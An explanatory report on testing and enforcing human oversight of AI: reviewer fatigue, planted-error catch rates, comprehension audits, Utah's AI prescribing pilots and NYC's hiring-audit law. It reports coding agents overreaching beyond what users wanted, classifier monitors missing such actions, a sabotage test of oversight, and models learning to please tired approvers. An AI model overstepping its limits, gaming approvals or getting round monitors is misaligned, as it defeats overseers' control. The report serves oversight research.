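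Turan applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions that he had chosen for their difficulty and labelled by hand. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the overseer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the finding that sending everything for review is worse depends on that assumption. He also points out that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Anthropic's testers became less reliable during their sessions, but they fell from 17% to 5%, far below the 100% at which the model starts.

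The formula also shows why it matters which cases the software sends for review. A tired overseer in this model still catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, so every extra review adds to the expected number caught. If the software left out actions at random, the overseer would catch fewer dangerous ones overall. Sending fewer cases helps only when the software leaves out mostly safe ones, which would have tired the overseer before the dangerous ones arrived.

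### Six overseers and 10,000 cases

Suppose each of the benefits office's six overseers has 140 working hours a month. Together they have 840 hours, which gives each of the 10,000 recommendations about five minutes. If a careful check of the claimant's documents takes fifteen minutes, they can do 3,360 careful checks, or about a third of the total. For each overseer, that is the difference between roughly 83 cases a day and 28. (The 2,000 cases in the previous section's example would get about 25 minutes each.)

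The office then has to choose which third to check. The figures used here to compare the options are also invented. As before, overseers catch 20% of errors when they look at everything quickly and 80% when they check carefully. Of the 10,000 recommendations, 2,000 would refuse or cut a benefit, and 60 of those are wrong, which we count as the serious errors. The office also has a risk score, based for example on missing documents or irregular income. The riskiest third of cases contains 70% of the serious errors and 70% of the others.

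| How the office uses its 840 hours | Errors caught (of 300) | Serious errors caught (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on every case | 60 | 12 |
| Fifteen minutes on a random third | 81 | 16 |
| Fifteen minutes on the riskiest third | 168 | 34 |
| Fifteen minutes on every refusal and cut, then on random others | 81 | 48 |

By the previous section's formula, reviewing a random sample of cases catches more errors than quickly checking every case only if the quick checks catch less than about 27% of errors. Choosing cases by risk catches the most errors overall, while choosing them by stakes protects the most people from wrongly losing money. Choosing by stakes also fits the law, which will often require a person's involvement in refusals and cuts anyway, as discussed in the previous section.

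Choosing cases by risk can also miss errors in a standard formula, because a risk score only picks out cases that look unusual and these errors may look routine. Robodebt's averages could easily have passed such a filter. The office should therefore keep some time for random checks, even though they catch fewer errors per hour. It could spend 500 hours on the 2,000 refusals and cuts, 75 hours on 300 random cases, and the remaining 265 hours on the 1,060 riskiest of the others. The random cases would contain about nine errors a month, enough to give an early hint of a problem that the risk score misses.

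This assumes that a careful check catches 80% of errors and that overseers stay careful once they have fewer cases. The calculation also excludes time for breaks, meetings and writing up problems, so the true capacity would be lower.

### Whether attention can be restored

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that most of the bad results come from poorly designed review processes. Few people read the fiftieth identical prompt carefully, but they might do better if they saw fewer cases, approved whole plans or had software handle the routine work. The evidence for these three remedies is uneven.

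Yan's experiment shows that a smaller pile does not by itself make people careful. A third group of participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time once the time spent setting the rules was included. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, participants had approved 133. The benefits office should therefore not assume that a smaller pile will get it the 80%.

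Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one substantial one, and the 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people take it more seriously. But an agent can still make mistakes while carrying out a sound plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with twelve people each, using a web-browsing agent that lets users edit its plan before it starts. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In the most common error, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three of the six people affected noticed.

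In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the two displays. In the third study, people using a redesigned display found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) likewise warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Approving a plan is therefore a good way to catch a misunderstood task, but someone still has to check the result.

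Giving reviewers better evidence when they decide seems to help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only the last step doesn't reveal that the file contains the raw invoices.

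Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% when the display showed the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step, and 24.2% when it also linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The improvement over the plain log could be due to chance, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

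Even so, the best display was a large improvement over the conventional prompt, though it raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. An office that adopted something similar would have to accept fewer checks per person or hire more people.

Automatic filters have the strongest results, at least for catching clearly dangerous commands, but they do less well on harder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude went further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic's changes reduced its miss rate on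 them from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That is sensible advice, but it relies on people paying attention to the few cases left to them. The classifier's results say nothing about whether they do, and Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt it. For the benefits office, a filter would be most useful for errors that software can find reliably, such as a recommendation that does not match the income on a payslip. The overseers could then spend their time on cases that need judgement. (A later section deals with using AI systems as auditors.)

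### Losing the skill to check

People can also become worse at checking over the years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents. Overseers who only approve recommendations lose the habit of gathering evidence and working out answers themselves. New staff may never learn how, and after enough years there may be nobody in the benefits office who can calculate a difficult claim by hand.

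The position paper draws on other people's studies, and direct evidence about people who oversee agents is still preliminary. It considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while keeping track of a long and changing task. So far, many Claude Code users have adapted by checking less. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

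Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that employers enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks. If each of the six overseers in the benefits office spent one seven-hour day a month deciding claims unaided, it would take 42 hours, or 5% of their time. They could do 168 careful checks in those hours, but the claims they decided would be real work too. This seems a reasonable use of their time if it keeps them able to tell when the system is wrong.

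Careless approvals can also damage the system. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model trained on tired people's approvals may learn to produce whatever is easiest to approve. If the benefits office's overseers caught only 60 errors a month, they would approve 2,880 wrong recommendations a year. A provider that trained its system on those approvals would teach it that all 2,880 were correct. The office could avoid this by giving the provider only the decisions its overseers had checked carefully.

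## Testing whether human oversight works

The benefits office example has so far assumed that overseers catch 20% of errors in quick checks and 80% in careful ones. A real office would have to measure its own *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that overseers detect and correct. Without that figure, the office could not meet the burden of proof that Green proposes.

### Why the override rate is not enough

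The override rate is easy to collect, because software can log every rejection. But it depends on how often the system is wrong, how often overseers notice, and how often they reject an output that was right:

*override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate, and *f* is the false alarm rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that overseers reject.

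An override rate can be low because the system is good or because the overseer is inattentive. For example, imagine two offices that each handle 10,000 recommendations, where nobody rejects a correct one. In the first office, the system makes 100 errors and the overseers catch them all. In the second, it makes 500 errors and they catch 100. Both offices have an override rate of 1%, but the second sends out 400 wrong decisions. A high rate is no better as evidence that oversight works, as the hiring and lending experiment showed. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but the rate alone won't show what caused it.

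### Planting known errors

A *planted error* is a known wrong output that the office inserts into the overseers' work. Anthropic did this when it put one dangerous command into each tester's coding session. Airport security does it too, by adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The benefits office could do it in five steps:

1. Define a wrong output. Two experienced caseworkers decide each test case from the documents alone, and the office uses only cases on which they agree.
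2. Build the test cases from closed files, with a false recommendation attached. The mix should resemble the real errors. A fifth of the office's errors are wrongful refusals or cuts, so a fifth of the planted ones should be too.
3. Mix the cases into ordinary work, unmarked, across all six overseers, at different times of day and on both busy and quiet days. Include some cases with correct recommendations, to measure false alarms.
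4. Count an error as caught only if the overseer both detected and corrected it.
5. Compare the result with a limit that the office set before the test.

Planting too many errors at once can distort the result, because people read more carefully when errors are common. If the office planted 200 in one month, the share of wrong recommendations in the overseers' work would rise from 3% to 4.9%. Spreading the same 200 over four months would keep the share at about 3.5%, and each overseer would see about eight planted errors a month.

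This method tests only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. An office that believed income averaging was valid would never have planted an averaged debt as a mistake. An office therefore also needs someone from outside the team to decide a random sample of approved claims again, without seeing the system's recommendation.

### Reading the result

Suppose the overseers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, or 60%. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

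*±1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) / n)*

where *n* is the number of planted errors. This comes to about 7 percentage points, so the true catch rate probably lies between 53% and 67%. If real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, about 120 of the office's 300 monthly errors still go out, or somewhere between 100 and 140.

Splitting the results by time of day or workload widens the margins of error. If overseers caught 70 of 100 planted errors in the morning and 50 of 100 in the afternoon, the 20-point difference would have a margin of about 13 points, so it would probably be real. A 10-point difference could easily be chance. Each overseer would see only about 33 planted errors, so individual scores would have a margin of 17 points, which is too wide for ranking overseers.

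Even a low false alarm rate can do a lot of damage, because most recommendations are correct. Suppose overseers reject 8 of 200 correct test cases, or 4%. At that rate, they would wrongly reject 388 of the 9,700 correct recommendations each month, more than twice the 180 errors they catch. If each rejection took effect immediately, the office would make fewer mistakes without its overseers. Assuming all mistakes are equally serious, overseers who catch 60% of errors do more good than harm only if their false alarm rate stays below about 1.9% (180 ÷ 9,700). A second review of every rejection would reduce most of this harm to a delay.

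The limit should come from the number of wrong decisions that the office is prepared to send out:

*minimum catch rate = 1 − (tolerable errors ÷ expected errors)*

If the office will tolerate 90 missed errors a month, overseers must catch at least 70%. To allow for chance, the office should require the lower end of the margin of error to meet that minimum, which means at least 152 catches out of 200. The overseers who caught 120 clearly fail. The office would then have to stop using the system for these decisions until it had fixed the problem and repeated the test. If the provider halved the errors to 150, the minimum would fall to 40% and the same overseers would pass, provided the remaining errors were no harder to spot. The office should set the minimum in writing before the test, because managers who have promised savings will be tempted to lower it after a bad result.

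### Planting errors without harming anyone

Planting errors means deceiving staff during real work, and a mistake in the test could cost a claimant money. The software should block every planted recommendation from taking effect, even after an overseer approves it, and someone outside the team should check each day that none got through. Copies of closed files under invented names are safer than altered live claims because no real person is waiting for the outcome, but the office still needs a lawful basis for reusing the files. If nobody can reliably separate a test from real work, as in an emergency control room, it is better to run the test in a simulator.

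Overseers should know that the office plants errors, but not which cases contain them. Knowing this may make them check more carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites experimental evidence from 1996 that people who feel accountable for their decisions verify more and show less automation bias. A single announced test would therefore probably overstate how well overseers normally check cases. Continually planting a small number of errors avoids much of this problem, and any extra care it produces also benefits real claimants.

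Managers should not punish people for individual misses, because overseers who fear punishment can protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, which raises false alarms. They may also learn to recognise the test files, for example because the copies lack the usual notes from earlier calls. The catch rate would then rise without any improvement in ordinary work.

Testing also takes up time that overseers could spend on claimants' cases. At fifteen minutes each, 200 planted cases take 50 hours, or about 1.5% of the overseers' time over four months, and the correct test cases would double that. Afterwards the office has to remove all the test cases from its statistics and from any data it sends the provider for training.

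### How much a clean sample proves

A reviewer often has to decide what to conclude from a sample that contains no errors at all. If a share *p* of all cases is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one wrong one is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

because each case has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, and all *n* must be sound for the sample to be clean.

After the overseers have caught 180 errors, about 1.2% of the approved recommendations are still wrong. A reviewer who reads 50 approved recommendations has only a 45% chance of coming across an error. The chance rises to 95% if the reviewer reads 250.

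The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of *p* at which such a sample would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a reviewer finds no errors in 250 cases, the error rate is probably below 3/250, or 1.2%.

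The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample and that the reviewer would recognise every error. But reviewers can miss errors, just as overseers do. If this reviewer notices only 60% of errors, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (0.6 × 250), or 2%.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses among pre-approved topical treatments. Doctors check its work in three stages, according to a company post quoted in ABC News's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.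 After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a person.

Accounts of the details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

To move to the next stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. If the system misses a benchmark, it does not advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Utah has set limits in advance, which many deployers don't do, but agreement with physicians is a poor measure to base them on.

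If no serious adverse event occurs among the first 100 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% for the event rate. That limit applies to the system and its physicians together, because the physicians may have stopped a dangerous prescription. The agreement rate is also imprecise with only 100 patients, since 95 agreements are consistent with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. More seriously, if physicians approved everything without reading it, agreement would be 100% and the system would advance to the next stage. A second physician helps only if both physicians read the case. Planting some wrong prescriptions at this stage, and blocking them from being sent, would show whether they do.

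The second stage tests the system without a prior check. If the limit of 500 includes the first 100, this stage adds 400 patients, and finding no serious harm among them would put the rate of serious harm below 0.75%. A harm that affects one patient in a thousand would have only a 33% chance of appearing at least once in those 400. The company chose acne partly because treatment is low risk, so serious events would probably be rare even if the system often picked the wrong cream. The physician's review of every case can find such errors, but by then the patient may have used the cream for days.

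The strength of the evidence from the third stage depends on how many prescriptions the system writes. If it wrote 1,000 a month, a physician would read about 100, and finding no errors in a month would put the error rate below 3%. Six months without errors would lower that limit to 0.5%, if the system had not changed during that time. The sample can reveal that the system is getting worse, but it does little for the other 90% of patients, whose wrong prescriptions are discovered only if they or the system report a problem.

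The physicians are also close to the company. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the team that oversees the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring, but the state requires monthly reports and says it verifies the key figures. Nolla already claims that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, above the 95% target. That figure does not show whether the remaining cases involved mistakes or only differences in preference.

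An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has similar weaknesses. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the early results came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) shows that the state invited its Medical Board to examine the data and proposed looking at how often the system agrees with physicians and how often it hands over cases, but neither measures how often reviewers catch the system's errors.

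But Utah did make one good correction by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before Doctronic can advance, rather than 250 in total. With ten equal groups, the old rule would have meant 25 prescriptions in each, and having no errors in 25 is still consistent with an error rate of about 11%.

### Asking developers to explain AI-written work

Testing oversight with planted errors requires someone who knows the right answer, and such a person is hard to find when AI writes software faster than people can study it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand what they have approved.

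A steady review rate can hide a decline in reviewers' attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories, mostly from AI developers. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed near 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Cleaner code could explain some of that drop, so it is only suggestive evidence that reviewers paid less attention.

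In an audit, independent experts choose a contribution, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has no time to learn what it doesn't already know. For about ninety minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

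How well the team must understand its work depends on the topic. It needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process it followed, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field knows. At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

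The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass means there are gaps in a less critical part, which the team must close by a deadline. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The company must then pause the release and internal use of any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force while it decides.

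The number of audits follows from the formula for finding at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits. It would take two full-time auditors about three months (roughly 1,000 hours) and the company's staff about 150 hours. Even if all 22 teams passed, up to one contribution in eight could still be work that nobody properly understood.

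The proposal has reasonable answers to some objections. It bans disciplinary action and makes the organisation responsible for fixing problems, so that engineers don't become scapegoats. Short notice and follow-up questions make it hard to cram. Bodkin and colleagues answer the suggestion that AI could review AI by saying that nobody has shown such review to be adequate. Their answer to commercial pressure is weaker, because a company that runs the audits voluntarily can weaken them when a release is late. The best solution they offer is for someone outside the company to make the audits mandatory.

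The largest gap is that no company has tried this. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found few problems, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to expose gaps in their understanding. The pilot could help distinguish the two by including a few engineers who pose as the team behind work they have never seen, since an audit that passed them would be unable to detect a lack of understanding.

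Someone can also explain a design well and still miss a bug in it, so companies would need error tests too. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test a company's oversight by having an AI system try to sabotage research. The sabotage is in effect a planted error, although the test is mainly of automated monitors.

### Records that show oversight took place

Suppose a claimant challenges a refusal two years later. The office's log records that the system issued the refusal at 10:02 and that an overseer approved it at 10:07. It does not record whether the overseer had the authority to reverse the refusal that day, or whether the payment had already stopped at 10:05.

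Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can prove a fact such as whether a person could have intervened only if it connects the event to the relevant legal category and includes the relationship on which the answer depends. Even a tamper-evident log can lack both. To prove that a person could have intervened, the record must show that they had the authority and enough time to act. A deployer might therefore meet the EU AI Act's logging duty and still be unable to show that effective oversight was possible.

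The benefits office would already be recording what each overseer could see, how long they had and what they could change, so that it could judge blame fairly. Under Janssen's criterion, it would also record the legal type of the decision, such as a refusal that requires human involvement, and when the decision took effect. The record must show that the overseer had the power to override the decision at the time.

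Janssen considers these elements necessary but not sufficient, because a record can look complete and still be false. He plans to test the idea by giving three expert panels the same cases with different kinds of record, but has not reported results. If experts could settle the questions from ordinary logs, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. The example of the stopped payment suggests it is neither, at least for systems that act quickly.

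Such a record shows that an overseer could have intervened, but not that they were paying attention. The office should therefore store all its planted-error results, including the bad ones, alongside the case files, with the date and workload for each test. A court could then see that the overseer had five minutes and the power to stop the refusal, but worked in a team that was missing 40% of planted errors.

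## Writing a rule that can be checked and enforced

So far the benefits office has set its own minimum catch rate, so its managers could lower it after a bad result. An outside rule can prevent that, but only if someone can show that the office broke the rule and then make the office change.

### What an enforceable rule contains

Anyone drafting such a rule has to settle eight things. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias, is a useful case because it settles all eight on paper and still has a poor enforcement record. The table summarises the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the detailed rule under it. That rule took effect in July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

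| Part of the rule | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Employers and employment agencies, but not the vendors that build the tools |
| What triggers the duty | Using a tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement when screening people for a job or promotion |
| What they must do | Have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates ten business days before use |
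| How the auditor measures it | Impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both combined |
| What evidence they must keep | The published summary, for at least six months after they last use the tool |
| Who checks | DCWP |
| What follows from a breach | A civil penalty, with each day of unlawful use counting as a separate violation |
| Who may change the rule | The City Council for the law, DCWP for the details |

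Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results", according to DCWP's published guidance. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies with the law by publishing that figure. Publication still has some value, because other laws prohibit discrimination and a rejected applicant could use the figure in a claim.

### Precise or broad, process or result

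A *precise rule* describes the required conduct exactly, such as "an overseer must spend at least ten minutes on every refusal". Anyone with the log can check whether an overseer followed it. But an overseer can comply by leaving a file open for ten minutes without reading it, and the rule becomes outdated once better software lets overseers check a refusal properly in four minutes.

A *broad standard* states an aim, such as "appropriate human oversight", and leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. It can cover problems that nobody foresaw, and it stays useful over time. But an office can call whatever it already does appropriate, and years may pass before a court disagrees. Businesses often dislike broad standards too. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) testified for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on a package of New York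 City bills, and objected that several of them would require compliance with standards that nobody had yet defined. The Chamber is a business lobby that doubts the bills are needed at all, but it is right that companies cannot prepare to meet undefined standards.

Drafters also have to choose between requiring a process and requiring a result. "Test the overseers every year" requires a process, and an office can evade it by running the test and ignoring the outcome. Processes also go out of date when the technology changes and people keep performing a check that no longer finds anything. "Send out no more than 90 wrong decisions a month" requires a result. The office can choose the cheapest way to meet that limit, but it could cheat by counting only the errors that claimants report. The limit would also need revising if the number of claims doubled. Requiring results works badly for rare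 disasters, because years without one are weak evidence of safety.

Local Law 144 requires a process and describes part of it very precisely.

### The impact ratio

An auditor under Local Law 144 starts with the *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects, and then calculates

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

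The ratio is unstable for small groups. In one of the city's worked examples, the tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%), which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such jumps but means nobody sees how the tool treats those groups.

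For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. But employers rarely interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, and the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 16 of whom are men. The published ratio is 1.0, but the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25.

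Missing information can matter even more. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months, and 83% of them lacked the sex or race of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the range within which a group's true selection rate must lie:

*s ÷ (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)*

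Here *a* is the number of known applicants from the group, *s* is the number of them selected, and *x* is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit is the rate if they all belonged to it and the tool selected them. If 50 people of unknown sex had also applied in the first example, the rate for women could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. If the men's rate stayed at 50%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be between 0.53 and 1.2.

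By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Even as published, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. About 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of records from real applicants, and some auditors generated the scores at random. Audits with random scores could not have revealed bias, because such scores treat every group alike, whatever the real tool does. The law permits test data when there are too few real records, and DCWP chose not to set requirements for it. The formula is exact, but, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules let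 the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Employers who decide that the law does not cover them

DCWP's rule defines "substantially assist or replace" to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that weights a tool's score at 34% and two other criteria at 33% each must have an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 32% and raises the others to 34%, it doesn't need one, although hardly any applicant would notice a difference.

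*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them. A lawyer quoted by Law360 said that an employer can "sort of unilaterally opt out". An employer that wrongly treats itself as exempt still breaks the law. But whether the law applies depends on how much weight recruiters give to a score, and only the employer knows that.

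This makes it very hard to measure compliance from outside. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all such software scores people.

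When no audit can be found for an employer, the employer might not use a tool, might give the tool too little weight for the law to apply, might have put the audit on an obscure page, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit does not prove a breach. The published audits probably show better results than a full set would, because an employer that sees a bad ratio in a private test has a reason to reconsider whether the law applies to it.

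The drafters could have avoided much of this by tying the duty to a visible act, such as buying or switching on a tool that scores applicants. They could also have required employers who consider themselves exempt to file a short signed explanation. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a provider exempt a system on the high-risk list by concluding that it does not pose a high risk. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025) criticises this kind of self-assessment for diluting the protection. But the provider must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request, so a regulator can check it.

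### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such bias audits for employers and so gains from stricter enforcement.) Even with better call handling, an employer that fails to give applicants the required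 notice would be unlikely to face a complaint, because applicants learn about a hiring tool from that notice.

DCWP had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had published the results. DCWP had a formal workbook for such investigations and access to the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the check missed employers that had published nothing, where the worst breaches were likely to be.

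DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Those refusals leave the main weakness in place, because DCWP will not find evidence of widespread violations if it does not look for them.

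Enforcement may soon get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, more money and staff, and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities. None of this required changing the text of Local Law 144, which shows how much a rule's effect depends on the body that enforces it.

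### Rewriting a vague duty

Vague wording is common because it is easy to agree on. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The phrase "where appropriate" makes the promise unenforceable, because a company that allowed no outside tests could say that none had been appropriate, and nobody could prove it wrong. Still, a stricter text might have attracted fewer signatures, and a declaration can be a step towards a law.

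Suppose the law requires the benefits office to "ensure appropriate human oversight". A drafter could replace this one part at a time with a duty that can be checked. The new wording is in italics.

1. *The benefits office* ... The original did not say whether the office or the software company had to act.
2. ... *whenever the system recommends refusing, cutting or ending a benefit* ... This applies however much weight anyone gives the recommendation, so the office cannot opt out as New York's employers can.
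3. ... *must have an overseer decide the case before the decision takes effect, with the claimant's documents to hand and written authority to reject the recommendation.* This secures causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions for effective oversight.
4. *Each year, the overseers must correct at least 152 of 200 planted errors and wrongly reject no more than 4 of 200 correct test cases.* By the previous section's formula, 152 catches show with reasonable confidence that the true catch rate is at least 70%. Without the second limit, overseers could pass by rejecting everything.
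5. *For five years, the office must keep a record of what each overseer could see, when they decided and when the decision took effect, together with all test results.*
6. *A reviewer whom the office does not choose must plant the errors and decide again a random sample of approved cases.* The sample is there to find errors that nobody thought to plant.
7. *If the overseers fail the test, the office must stop acting on such recommendations within five working days, until the overseers pass a new one.*
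8. *Only the ministry may change these figures, and it must publish its reasons a month before a change takes effect.*

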